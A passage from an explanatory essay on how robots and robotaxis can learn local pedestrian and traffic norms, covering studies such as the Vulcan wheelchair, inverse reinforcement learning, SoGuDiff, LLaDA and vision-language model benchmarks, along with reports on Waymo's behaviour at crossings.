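| Average passing distance | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

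The passes are the best evidence that the method worked, because each was a separate encounter. The tiny p-values for the average positions overstate the evidence, because the software estimated positions 20 to 50 times a second and successive readings from the same drive are nearly identical. Passing distance hardly changed, as Johnson and Kuipers expected, since the new planner used the same safety calculations as the old one.

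### When people react to the robot

Pedestrians in the corridors also moved about 15 to 20 centimetres to their right when Vulcan used the new planner. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people could predict the chair more easily and so followed the custom more closely. But a wheelchair that keeps to its own right leaves more space on an oncoming person's right, and people may simply have moved into it. Pedestrians did not shift significantly at doorways and other boundaries.

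On either explanation, the robot changes the behaviour it is measuring. Vulcan collected its original counts while driving itself around, so some of the people it counted were walking round a wheelchair in the middle of the corridor.

Suppose 48% of people in a town keep right when no robot is present, and the rest keep left. If a robot that keeps to one side leads another 10% of people to do the same, a robot that keeps right will count 58% on the right, and one that keeps left will count 62% on the left. In both cases, the robot's own side will appear to be the local norm. If p is the natural share of people who keep right and s is the share the robot moves to its side, this happens whenever p lies between 0.5 − s and 0.5 + s.

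This does little harm with passing sides, because the town is so evenly divided that it hardly has a custom to break. It matters more with precedence. If a heavy wheelchair always goes first through doors, nearly everyone will wait for it, and a learner could take this as proof that people grant wheelchairs priority, when they are only trying not to get hit. To avoid this error, the learner should use encounters between people who are out of the robot's way.

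Robotaxis could affect pedestrians in a similar way. Scientific American describes a paper in which Adam Millard-Ball treats a crossing as a game of chicken between a driver and a pedestrian. The pedestrian weighs the risk of being hit against a wait of unknown length. If robotaxis reliably stopped, that risk would fall and more people would step out. A fleet trained on today's pedestrians would then make worse predictions, because its reliable stopping would have changed how pedestrians behave.

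### Old counts in a new town

Suppose a wheelchair has observed 100 people, 70 of whom kept right, and its owner moves to a town where 80% of people keep left. After n new observations, it will on average have counted 70 + 0.2n people keeping right and 30 + 0.8n keeping left. The left count becomes larger when 0.6n exceeds 40, which takes 67 new observations. If the chair had observed 1,000 people before the move, in the same proportions, it would need 667.

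In the passing-side game, the chair loses 0.6 points per meeting by keeping to the wrong side in this town, or about 40 points over 67 meetings. That equals the right side's lead of 40 people in the old counts. The total loss is the same in a town where only 60% keep left, because the chair loses only 0.2 points per meeting but takes 200 meetings to switch sides.

The software could forget gradually. If each new observation reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, the chair would change sides after about 42 observations instead of 67. But its estimate would never be more reliable than one based on about 100 observations, and in a town where 55% keep right, it would choose the wrong side about 16% of the time by chance. When the owner can tell the chair that it has moved, shrinking the old counts to 7 and 3 works better. The chair then changes sides after an average of seven new observations.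 Gradual forgetting is more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as the rapid rise in the share of Tochigi drivers who stop.

### Inferring costs from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with people's behaviour and looks for the rewards and penalties that would explain it.

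Suppose two people are talking in a wide corridor, and anyone who wants to get past can walk between them or go round, which is 2 metres further. If everyone goes round, walking between the two must cost more than 2 metres of extra walking. If nobody goes round when the detour is 6 metres, it must cost less than 6. Real people are less consistent, so a common version of the method assumes that they usually choose the cheaper path. The odds of choosing path A over path B are then

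e^(cost of B − cost of A)

If each extra metre carries a penalty of 1 point and 80% of people make the 2-metre detour, the odds of a detour are 4 to 1, and the penalty for walking between the two people is 2 + ln 4, or about 3.4 points. Unlike a simple count of detours, the method can then predict that about 35% of people would make a 4-metre detour, even if nobody has ever had to.

Different reasons could explain the same cost, however. People may consider it rude to interrupt a conversation, or they may fear bumping into someone. A small delivery robot could pass between the two people without touching either, so whether it should do so depends on which reason applies.

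Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that features of people's paths, such as how much room they leave, vary between individuals and even from one walk to the next by the same person. A cost function fitted to one set of walks may therefore not suit another place. The calculation can also be slow, because the software may have to anticipate the paths of everyone nearby without knowing where they want to go.

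### A kitchen with two kinds of players

Researchers have used the method to learn a difference between cultural groups, though in a computer game rather than on a pavement. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cook who had to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A second cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. Players could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left them less time to earn points.

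In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers then trained one program on each group's play. For each program, they compared the average learned reward for the steps of sharing an onion with the average for cooking it. The reward for sharing, relative to cooking, was higher in the program trained on Latino players, both in the original kitchen and in six layouts that neither program had trained on.

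*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the training in detail. The data consisted of 2,958 short sequences that began when a player picked up an onion, and only 476 of them ended with the player sharing it. The researchers chose by hand the 18 numbers that described the kitchen to the programs at each moment, one of which showed whether there was an onion on the bridge. A wheelchair that learned this way could discover age precedence only if its engineers had thought to give it the relative ages of the people at the door.

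The programs learned each group's average, which reveals little about a given player. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, and the difference between men and women was twice as large as the difference between the two groups. Players whose partner had helped them in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while the others hardly changed. A robot in a real kitchen would influence the people it was learning from in the same way, and it could not determine from the data whether they thought sharing was a duty.

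### A penalty for the wrong side

Chen and colleagues chose the norm themselves, so they did not have to measure people's habits. They observed that it is hard to specify exactly how a person should walk but easy to specify a violation. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots, rewarding them for reaching a goal and penalizing them for collisions, and then added a small penalty for breaking a local rule.

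To teach a robot to keep right, for example, the researchers penalized it whenever an oncoming walker was between 1 and 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. They used similar penalty zones for overtaking and crossing paths. Approximate zones were enough. The robots learned much the same behaviour when the zones were 30% smaller, although training took 1,250 rounds instead of 700. Larger zones could make the training unstable.

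The robots were tested on 200 random encounters. For encounters between two robots, the table gives the percentage preference for the right-hand rule, which means passing on the right and overtaking on the left.

| Penalty during training | Passing | Overtaking | Average extra time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| For breaking the left-hand rule | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| For breaking the right-hand rule | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |

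The robots in the first row tended to both pass and overtake on the right, a convention unlikely to exist in any human town. With an earlier version of the method, two robots of different sizes and speeds passed each other on the left. Chen and colleagues attribute such habits largely to the random starting point and the examples that happened to come up in training. Simulated robots that train only with each other can therefore develop a custom that would confuse people.

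The penalty made it possible to choose which side the robots passed on, and it added a few hundredths of a second to each trip. The preference was somewhat weaker with four robots, where 88% of passes followed the right-hand rule. This is sensible, since the penalty is only one of the factors that determine a robot's path, and in a crowd it is sometimes better to accept it.

Chen's team also put the right-handed version on a real vehicle, which made ten trips at walking pace among students and tourists. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The team reports that the vehicle "generally respected social norms" but gives no count of passes on each side, so Vulcan's experiment is stronger evidence on this point.

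The vehicle kept right because the researchers knew that people in North America do, not because it had learned this by watching people. The two methods could complement each other. Training the four-robot version took about nine hours, which is too long to repeat every time a machine crosses a border, but the machine could carry both a left-handed and a right-handed version and use a count like Vulcan's to choose between them.

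### Copying millions of paths

In imitation learning, a model receives many recorded paths, together with what the walker or robot could see at the time, and learns to produce similar ones without an explicit search for costs. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's mapping business Amap and Zhejiang University, used 7 million training examples, including 2 million paths reconstructed from internet videos of people exploring cities around the world, 1.7 million from simulations and 340,000 from real robots. A vision-language model, which learns from images and text and can answer questions about a scene, interprets the camera images, and a second network turns that interpretation into a path.

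Combining cities on this scale can hide differences between local customs. If half the walkers in the videos step 50 centimetres to the left of an oncoming person and half step the same distance to the right, a model that learned the average would walk straight into people. SocialNav's second network learns a range of possible paths instead of an average, but it still needs a cue, such as the language on shop signs, to select the right path for a given street. The people filming may also not follow local customs, since tourists make videos of city walks too. Recordings that identify the country, as ACME's do, would be better for learning local customs.

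Guo and colleagues argue that imitation alone misses the causes of normative behaviour, so they added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for following norms. In a simulated test, SocialNav scored 82.5 for "social compliance", compared with 36.1 for CityWalker, an earlier model that also learned from internet videos. The score is the share of each trip's distance that the robot travelled in permitted areas, with failed trips counted as zero. Failed trips account for much of the gap, since CityWalker completed only 47.8% of its trips and SocialNav completed 86.1%. On the trips they completed, CityWalker travelled about 76% of the distance in permitted areas and SocialNav about 96%.

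Compliance here means staying on pavements, crossings and paths, and off lawns and roads. It does not cover which side to pass on, personal space or who goes first. Guo and colleagues say they have not yet extended the reward to conventions that depend on context. Their results also suggest that the norm reward was not enough alone. It raised the compliance score from 78.2 to 82.5 in a model that had also trained on hand-drawn outlines of acceptable walking areas, written explanations of navigation decisions and general questions about images. In a model trained without those examples, the score fell slightly when the reward was added, from 69.8 to 68.1. Some of SocialNav's success therefore came from people marking where a robot may go, as well as from recordings of where people went.

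Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025), in *SocialNav-MoE*, trained a much smaller vision-language model to recommend the robot's next action in words. They had only 265 training images, which they doubled by simulating different light and weather. Their reward measures how close the model's wording is to a reference answer. This gives credit to good answers that an exact-match reward would reject, but "pass on the left" and "pass on the right" differ by only one word, so the wrong one could still score highly.

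The small model produced about 1.7 answers a second, while GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, produced about one every 5 seconds. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 70 centimetres between the small model's answers and nearly 6 metres between GPT-4o's, by which time most encounters in a corridor would be over.

### Frequency and approval

All of these methods except Chen's penalty take human behaviour as their main evidence, which exposes them to the following objection:

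1. A machine that watches people can observe how often they do something.
2. Whether a social norm exists also depends on what people expect of each other and what they disapprove of.
3. People may approve of a common action, not care about it, or resent it.
4. Frequency alone therefore cannot show whether a common action is a norm, a harmless habit or a common breach.
5. A machine that treats common behaviour as correct will copy common breaches.

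The objection has little force for a pure convention, because a newcomer does best to copy the majority whether or not anybody would disapprove of the alternative. It matters much more for yielding, where one person can gain by making another worse off. In JAF's 2021 count, only 12.1% of cars in Tokyo stopped for pedestrians at crossings without signals. A robotaxi that imitated those drivers would have driven past people about 88% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning would have produced a reward function that gave more weight to avoiding a stop than to sparing a pedestrian the wait. That may well describe what those drivers preferred, but it is not evidence that anybody thought they were right.

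The fourth step is correct but applies less widely than it seems to, because cameras record more than how often people do something. They also record people apologizing, looking annoyed, or behaving differently when a police car is nearby. Frequency is also some evidence of approval, since people often conform because they expect others to disapprove if they don't. A machine that copied the majority would probably get most everyday norms right. Its mistakes would mostly occur where many people break a rule in a way that disadvantages someone else, which is also where copying does the most harm.

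### Robotaxis at marked crossings

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler's experience in San Francisco looks like an example of such copying. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen of Waymo's driverless taxis failing to stop for him at a marked crossing, according to a summary of his article in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024). Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* adds that many human drivers in his video also failed to stop.

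Waymo gave a different explanation. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, the company said its cars account for signs of a pedestrian's intentions, such as forward motion, and for the speed and proximity of other vehicles. It also said a car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

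At least three explanations fit what Fowler saw. The cars may have learned from human drivers not to stop. They may have predicted that he would wait, since in the video he took one step off the kerb and then stood still to see what they would do. Or they may have been reacting to cars in the next lane, which could have hit him if a stopped robotaxi had encouraged him to cross. His recordings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Nor can a failure rate be calculated from a dozen failures without knowing how many cars did stop.

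A better test would use several crossings that have the same layout but differ in how often human drivers stop. Volunteers would approach each crossing in the same way, when no other cars were near. If the robotaxis stopped less often where local drivers also stopped less often, the most likely explanation would be imitation. If they stopped for people who kept walking and drove past people who paused, the most likely explanation would be prediction.

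A car's predictions can also influence the data later used to train its model. At 35 miles per hour, a car that brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop, so it has to decide whether to brake while the pedestrian is still near the kerb. If it keeps going, a sensible person waits, and the recording shows someone who did not cross. A model trained on many such recordings would learn that people with one foot in the road usually wait, and a car using it would be even less likely to stop for them.

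In another case, a robotaxi broke the law along with human drivers, but not because it had copied them. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board that six vehicles, including a Waymo, illegally passed a school bus stopped in Texas with its red lights flashing. The Waymo had been the first to stop. It sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and drove on after the worker wrongly answered "No". Someone who knew only that six vehicles had passed the bus might have concluded that the Waymo had learned a bad local habit.

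Robotaxis have continued to have close calls with pedestrians. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found some, and notes Waymo's claim that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause serious injuries. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) describes a car that narrowly missed a toddler in a crosswalk. These reports raise safety concerns, but they are not evidence that the cars are imitating people, because a car can also come too close to a pedestrian when it detects them late.

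### Sanctions, corrections and legal limits

A machine can learn more about what people approve of by watching how they respond when someone breaches a norm. Suppose pedestrians complain about 1 in 100 cars that drive past them in towns where they accept this, and about 5 in 100 in towns where they resent it. If a robotaxi saw 100 cars drive past, hearing six complaints would be about 320 times as likely in a resentful town as in an accepting one. Hearing none would be about 60 times as likely in an accepting town. A machine that also recorded complaints could therefore distinguish between two towns where cars stop equally often.

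The people who complain are not always the people whom the rule protects. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports an August 2026 collision between an empty Waymo and two other cars. Waymo said its car had stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, as Colorado law requires at intersections even without painted lines. The drivers of the other cars said it had stopped for no apparent reason. A machine that learned from horns and angry drivers might learn from a few such incidents not to stop for pedestrians, who have no horn and may be too far away to be heard.

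Official penalties are less ambiguous, but they are rare and don't always apply to machines. Ionescu quotes Fowler's complaint that a computer driver in California could not yet get a meaningful traffic ticket in 2024. A robotaxi company could still use records of tickets given to human drivers to learn which common actions count as breaches.

Another remedy is to ask people about norms directly. Malle and colleagues did this in a survey about what people are supposed to do in a library or on a beach, and collected information that a camera could not have provided. A wheelchair could ask its user similar questions after a doubtful encounter, such as whether it should have let the other person go first. It should ask only when the answer would change what it does, because users won't want to be questioned at every doorway. It should also hear from bystanders, since a user who is always in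 a hurry may teach it to push ahead of others.

Asking people can also reveal that they expect something different from a machine than from a human driver. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco resident admits she rolls through stop signs when she thinks it is safe. She doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that makes a full stop on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust one to judge the risk. A machine that only watched her drive would learn the rolling stop but not her doubts about letting a machine do it. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

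Legal limits are a more direct safeguard than penalties against copying common breaches of the law. Suppose a model trained on local drivers assigns a penalty of 4 to stopping at a crossing and 1 to driving on. If engineers add 5 to the penalty for driving past a pedestrian, that option totals 6 and the car will stop. But further training on drivers who don't stop could raise the penalty for stopping to 7 and reverse the decision. A legal limit removes the illegal option before the planner compares penalties, so the car can't choose it, however many breaches appear in the training data.

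A limit works only if the machine can detect when it applies, so a car still has to predict whether someone is about to cross, even when that is unclear. The limit also has to come from a law, and no law covers whether the old man or the teenager should go through the doorway first. If a wheelchair cannot learn this by watching people, somebody will have to tell it.

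## Giving a machine the local norm in rules, settings or words

Engineers often know a local custom before their robot arrives, and they can give it to the robot as a setting, as survey results, or in words. For example, people in American hospital corridors mostly keep right, and a robot that had to discover this for itself would get in their way while learning. Providing the custom in advance saves a lot of observation, but the robot then depends on whoever wrote the custom down.

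### One-way gates in a map

*System for robot movement that is informed by cultural conventions* (Webster and Madhivanan, 2022), an Amazon patent, describes a regional setting for robots. A robot's occupancy map shows which parts of a building are free and which are blocked. The invention adds virtual one-way gates at chosen places on this map, so the robot tends to keep right in hallways in the United States and left in Japan.

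Suppose a hallway runs north to south. An engineer could draw a line across it on the map and put a gate in each half, so that the robot can go north only through the eastern half and south only through the western half. It would then keep right in both directions. For Japan, the engineer would reverse both gates so that the robot keeps left.

A gate is stricter than the Vulcan wheelchair's social cost, which other costs can outweigh. If a trolley blocks the only gate a robot may use, the robot has to wait even if the other half of the hallway is empty. Engineers could reduce this problem by placing gates further apart, since the robot can use the whole width between them, but it would then keep to the local side less consistently.

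The patent's two examples match the recordings by Marpally and colleagues, but a country is often too large an area for one setting. A single setting for Japan would put a guide robot's user on the wrong side of an escalator in either Tokyo or Osaka. The evidence for the patent is that its idea is simple and the custom is real, since a patent doesn't have to show that people find a robot easier to pass.

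### A planner with four settings

*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with four settings that its operator can change without retraining it: how much distance to keep, which side to pass on, how readily to yield, and how carefully to avoid going through groups. Each setting ranges from −1 to +1. For the passing side, +1 means a strong preference for the right-hand rule, −1 a strong preference for the left-hand rule, and 0 no preference. For the other three, a higher number makes the robot more considerate.

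To make example paths for training the planner, the researchers had a separate program generate many possible paths for each scene and keep several of those with the best scores, which depended on the settings. To vary how much space the robot left, for example, they changed the radius of a zone around each person between 0.5 and 3.7 metres, using distances from Edward Hall's work on personal space. In each example, only one of the four settings differed from zero.

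They then trained a diffusion model, which learns to create paths by removing noise. They added random noise to the example paths and trained a neural network to estimate what they had added. To plan a new path, the software starts with random points and uses the network's estimates to correct them in 20 steps. At each step, it works out one correction from the scene alone and another for each active setting, and combines them:

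correction = scene + Σ wᵢ (scene with setting i − scene)

The weights wᵢ add up to 5 and are split equally between the active settings. Suppose the scene alone would move one point of the path 2 cm to the left, and the scene with "pass on the right" would move it 1 cm to the right. The difference is 3 cm to the right. If this is the only active setting, its weight is 5 and the point moves 15 − 2 = 13 cm to the right. If all four settings are active, its weight is 1.25 and the point moves 3.75 − 2 = 1.75 cm to the right before the effects of the other three are added.

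The software creates five paths in this way and chooses one based on collision risk, progress and smoothness. Another program then adjusts the path to fit the robot's physical limits and the clearance it needs. If this fails, the robot stops. In one test, removing this second program cut the share of successful trips from 96% to 70%.

In 500 simulated crowds, SoGuDiff with neutral settings reached its goal 99% of the time, compared with 81% to 98% for ten other planners. The researchers then changed one setting at a time in 500 more structured scenes, such as corridors and head-on meetings. The passing figures below are converted from an average score, assuming each encounter counted as +1 for the right-hand rule or −1 for the left-hand rule.

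| Setting changed | What the researchers measured | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Average distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 2.38 m | 3.28 m |
| Passing side | Encounters that followed the right-hand rule | 15% | 54% | 88% |
| Yielding | Time spent cutting in front of someone | 3.00% | 2.31% | 0.58% |
| Groups | Time spent between people walking together | 20.00% | 17.97% | 7.54% |

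Every setting had the intended effect, but the passing-side setting was close to all-or-nothing. At +0.5, the robot already followed the right-hand rule in 87% of encounters, so an operator could not use this setting to express a weak local preference.

The settings also affected each other. With distance at +1, the robot spent no time between people walking together, a better result than the group setting achieved. Raising distance from −1 to +1 also raised the share of encounters that followed the right-hand rule from 43% to 62%, so an operator who only wanted the robot to leave more space would also change which side it tended to pass on.

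The settings had less effect when combined, as the split weights would suggest. When the researchers told the robot to keep left, leave plenty of space and yield less, it kept left in only about 62% of encounters. In a town where 80% of people keep left, that robot would pick the same side as the person it met about 57% of the time, assuming they choose independently. A robot that always kept left would match 80% of the time, and one that chose at random would match 50% of the time.

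The simulated pedestrians avoided each other but ignored the robot, so the planner could not rely on them to get out of its way. However, this meant the simulation did not include how people respond to a robot that follows their customs. Schaible and colleagues also ran the software on a small wheeled robot, which passed a person on the left or right according to its setting. They filmed these trials but give no counts, and they did not ask people in different countries whether the robot seemed polite.

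SoGuDiff also doesn't specify what the settings should be. An operator in Bucharest might take the distance from Sorokowska and colleagues' survey, although it covered only conversation. The yielding setting is the same for everyone the robot meets, so it can't make the robot wait for the old man at a doorway but go ahead of the teenager.

### Asking people about a lift

A survey can help engineers decide how a machine should treat different people. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot study by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, about a mail-carrying robot that needs to take a lift. The researchers asked eight people online about twelve situations. The mail was either urgent or not. The other person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair, and was either already in the lift or waiting for it.

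Respondents ranked four things the robot could do in each situation:

- let the person go ahead and take the next lift;
- stand still and do nothing;
- ask the person to get out, because it has urgent mail;
- explain that its mail is urgent and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

If the mail was urgent, respondents thought it best for the robot to talk to the person and worst for it to do nothing. If it was not urgent, they wanted the robot to give way and thought it worst for it to refuse. These answers did not depend on who the other person was or where they stood.

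The researchers used the rankings to train a program by trial and error. It received its largest reward for choosing the respondents' favourite action and its largest penalty for their least favourite. They then programmed a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, to recognize which of the twelve situations it was in and do what the respondents preferred. This hardly required machine learning, because the results amount to two rules: ask if the mail is urgent, and otherwise give way.

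The study had eight respondents, enough to demonstrate the method but not to establish a norm. Even if six of the eight had preferred the same action, the share of the wider population who agreed could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. Respondents could also choose only from the listed actions, so the survey could not show whether they would have preferred the robot to move aside and then ask.

A survey designed for age precedence would also be much longer. Adding three age groups and two levels of crowding would turn 12 situations into 72, and the researchers would have to repeat the survey wherever they thought the answers might differ. Even then, the robot would have no guidance for situations the survey left out.

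The wording of the question also matters, because people may not want a robot to behave as a person would. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes later research that combined observations of how people use lifts with an online survey about robots. Participants often found human-like behaviour intuitive but did not always expect a robot to follow human conventions, particularly about who gets in first and where to stand. Engineers who asked only "Who should go first?" would miss this difference, so they also need to ask what should happen when one of the two is a robot.

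### Reading the local traffic code

On the road, the authorities have already written many of the answers down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, developed LLaDA, an early system that uses a local driver's handbook to adapt a driving plan. It works in four steps:

1. It receives a plan, such as "turn right on red", a description of the scene, and any unexpected event, such as another driver honking.
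2. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, picks one or two keywords from this information.
3. The software finds the paragraphs in the local handbook that contain those keywords.
4. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs and rewrites the plan.

For a Californian driver in New York City, the model changed "turn right on red" to an instruction not to turn on red unless a sign allows it. The model could not give accurate local instructions without the handbook.

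To evaluate the instructions, 24 people rated eight cases, each shown with the relevant local law. The published percentages match 192 separate ratings. Participants thought the instruction strictly followed the law in 70.3% of these ratings and found it very or extremely helpful in 82.8%. Some participants therefore found an instruction helpful without being sure it was legal.

One of the published examples shows how this could happen. An emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway, and LLaDA's instruction is to move right. But when traffic is queuing there, drivers in the left-hand lane have to move left and everyone else right, to open a path between them. LLaDA's instruction resembles the American rule and would put a driver in the left-hand lane in the ambulance's way. Li and colleagues present it as a success. They also mix up the driving sides of Singapore and California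 in a caption, although the system's advice to keep left in Singapore was correct.

The researchers also tested whether LLaDA could help a self-driving car adapt to driving in another country. They trained a planner on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's guidelines, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%.

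These gains are tiny, but LLaDA had little room to do better in this test. A plan to drive on the left in Boston would have been off by at least a lane's width, or about 3 metres. The tested planner's average error was only 0.63 metres without any local rules, so it must usually have stayed on the correct side already, probably because its input included the car's recent direction of travel.

LLaDA's keyword search can miss a rule that uses different words, so *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts laws and driving situations into the same categories and matches them by category. It reports that this method produced fewer invented rules than ordinary language models in tests on Chinese traffic law, using 5,897 driving scenarios. The project also added legal requirements to maps of nine areas in the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A car can look up a rule on a map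 much faster than a language model can read a handbook, but only where somebody has prepared the map.

A machine that finds the right rules can still fail when they conflict. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the traffic rules of five countries. The easiest questions involve one rule, and the hardest involve a rule that requires an action and another that forbids it. The paper tested 14 models that can interpret images, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Their accuracy fell as the questions became harder, most of all when rules conflicted. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of the questions correctly.

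Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Ma and colleagues also tested each country's rules separately, so the results do not show whether a model would stop applying one country's rules after crossing into another. Even a perfect score would cover only written rules. A car in Pittsburgh can get the rule against the Pittsburgh left from a driver's handbook, but not the fact that the oncoming driver may be waiting for it to turn first.

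### Choosing a polite path

A vision-language model can apply unwritten rules learned from its training data. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, used one to choose paths for Spot, a four-legged robot. Their software first predicts where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds and finds three to six paths that should avoid a collision. It draws and numbers these paths on the robot's camera image. The model describes each path, picks one and gives a reason. Simpler software then steers the robot and keeps reacting to people in the meantime.

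To get a fast enough model, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the best path in 4,851 images and trained a smaller model to imitate its choices. They then staged four scenes: a person cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, two people talking as they walked, two people taking photographs, and a queue at a vending machine. The robot was supposed to keep clear of the ladder, not pass between the people in either pair, and not push into the queue.

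Over three trials in each scene, the robot always reached its goal and never entered the areas it was supposed to avoid. At the ladder, it took an average of 28.5 seconds, while another planner took 29.1 seconds and hit the ladder. But 12 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. Fang and colleagues note that the model uses only the current image, so the robot could push into a queue if most of the people in it were out of view.

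In many countries, the right answer to each of the four scenes is much the same. Fang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to follow conventions "that most people obey daily", without saying where. The training images were recorded in Texas, while the team works in Singapore, where people tend to pass on the other side. None of the scenes tested which side the robot chose, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot would follow local custom in a corridor in either place.

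Models do less well on more varied scenes. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models 60 images taken from a robot's or walker's viewpoint and asked what the robot should do. GPT-4o gave the same action as the human annotators for 27 images and a version of Claude for 25. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on 265 similar images matched the annotators on 33, though its six-image lead over GPT-4o could easily be due to chance.

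The wording of the prompt made at least as much difference. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026), GPT-4o scored between 30 and 38 on 60 images from the same collection, depending on the instructions. It did best when told to explain its reasoning and "perform competitively against humans". With no such instructions it scored 33, six more than in the other paper. A model whose score depends this much on the prompt does not apply the norm reliably.

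The scoring also counts only one answer as correct when several may be acceptable. For one image, the annotators' answer was that the robot should turn left slowly, and the small model's was that it should stop. Few pedestrians would object to either. Current models may score higher than GPT-4o, but better models would not fix this problem with the scoring.

Neither set of prompts names a country or town. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that passing preferences and ideas of politeness vary, and that findings from one region may not apply in another. Researchers could easily test whether a model accounts for location by showing it the same picture of an empty-handed man walking towards the robot, with one prompt placing the corridor in Pittsburgh and another placing it in Tokyo. If the model chose the same side both times, it either had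 not learned the local convention or was not applying it. An engineer could then add "people here keep left" to the prompt and check whether the model followed it.

### Norms in less documented countries

A vision-language model can supply a local norm only if its training data described that norm, and people have written far more about some countries than others. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on norms from 16 countries, using 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either three fish or four. The plate with three is neutral, but the plate with four is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

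The model had to classify the behaviour in each picture as following a local norm, breaking one or being neutral. At least two of three annotators from the country had to agree on the correct answer. A model scored only if it got both pictures in a pair right, which would happen about 11% of the time with random guessing.

The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, got 25.3% of pairs right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. The models did worst on countries in the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. They also had more trouble recognizing broken norms and neutral behaviour than norms people were following. This is a problem for a robot choosing between paths, which most needs to recognize the path that would offend someone.

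Difficulty interpreting the pictures explains only part of the result. When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose, but only to 45.3% of the pairs. Training on 64,000 artificial pictures with explanations raised one small model's score from 14.9% to 27.7%. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the categories, since following a norm can be hard to tell apart from doing something neutral.

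*Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an earlier test. GPT-4V's accuracy on questions about pictures from 11 countries ranged from 43% to 72%, with a particularly large gap for Ethiopia.

Both tests are about culture in general. NormViz covers greetings, gifts, meals, festivals and public conduct, and a model that is wrong about how many fish to put on a plate may still be right about which side people walk on. But the models did badly on the Kenyan norms that researchers have tested, so a robot maker has no good reason to assume they are right about walking there. It would be safer to ask people in Nairobi and put their answers in the robot's settings.

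### Robotaxis in London and Tokyo

Robotaxi companies combine several of these methods. They can program the traffic code as fixed limits, set the driving side on a map, and use supervised driving to find out how people behave. People in London and Tokyo drive on the left, so a company from California has to change the driving side in both cities, but adapting to the rules for pedestrians takes more work.

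Drivers at a British zebra crossing must give way to anyone who has stepped onto it. Under a 2022 change to the Highway Code, they should also give way to people waiting to cross. Japanese law also covers both groups.

Crossing in the middle of a street is harder to reduce to a rule. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) lists "jaywalking pedestrians" among the city's difficulties, but Britain has no general offence of jaywalking. People may cross most roads wherever they like, and they often walk to the middle and wait for a gap. In Japan, pedestrians have to use a crossing if there is one nearby. A robotaxi should avoid hitting people in either country, even if they are crossing illegally. In London, it would often be wrong to expect people to walk to the nearest crossing, but if it stopped for everyone who looked across the road, it would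 make slow progress along busy streets such as Oxford Street.

Waymo has prepared for London in stages. Its cars arrived in autumn 2025, and safety drivers at first drove them manually, according to the Greek news site Flash, which relayed a Sky News report from spring 2026. Waymo used data from tens of thousands of miles in the city to train its software in simulation, then let the cars drive themselves with a person still in the driver's seat.

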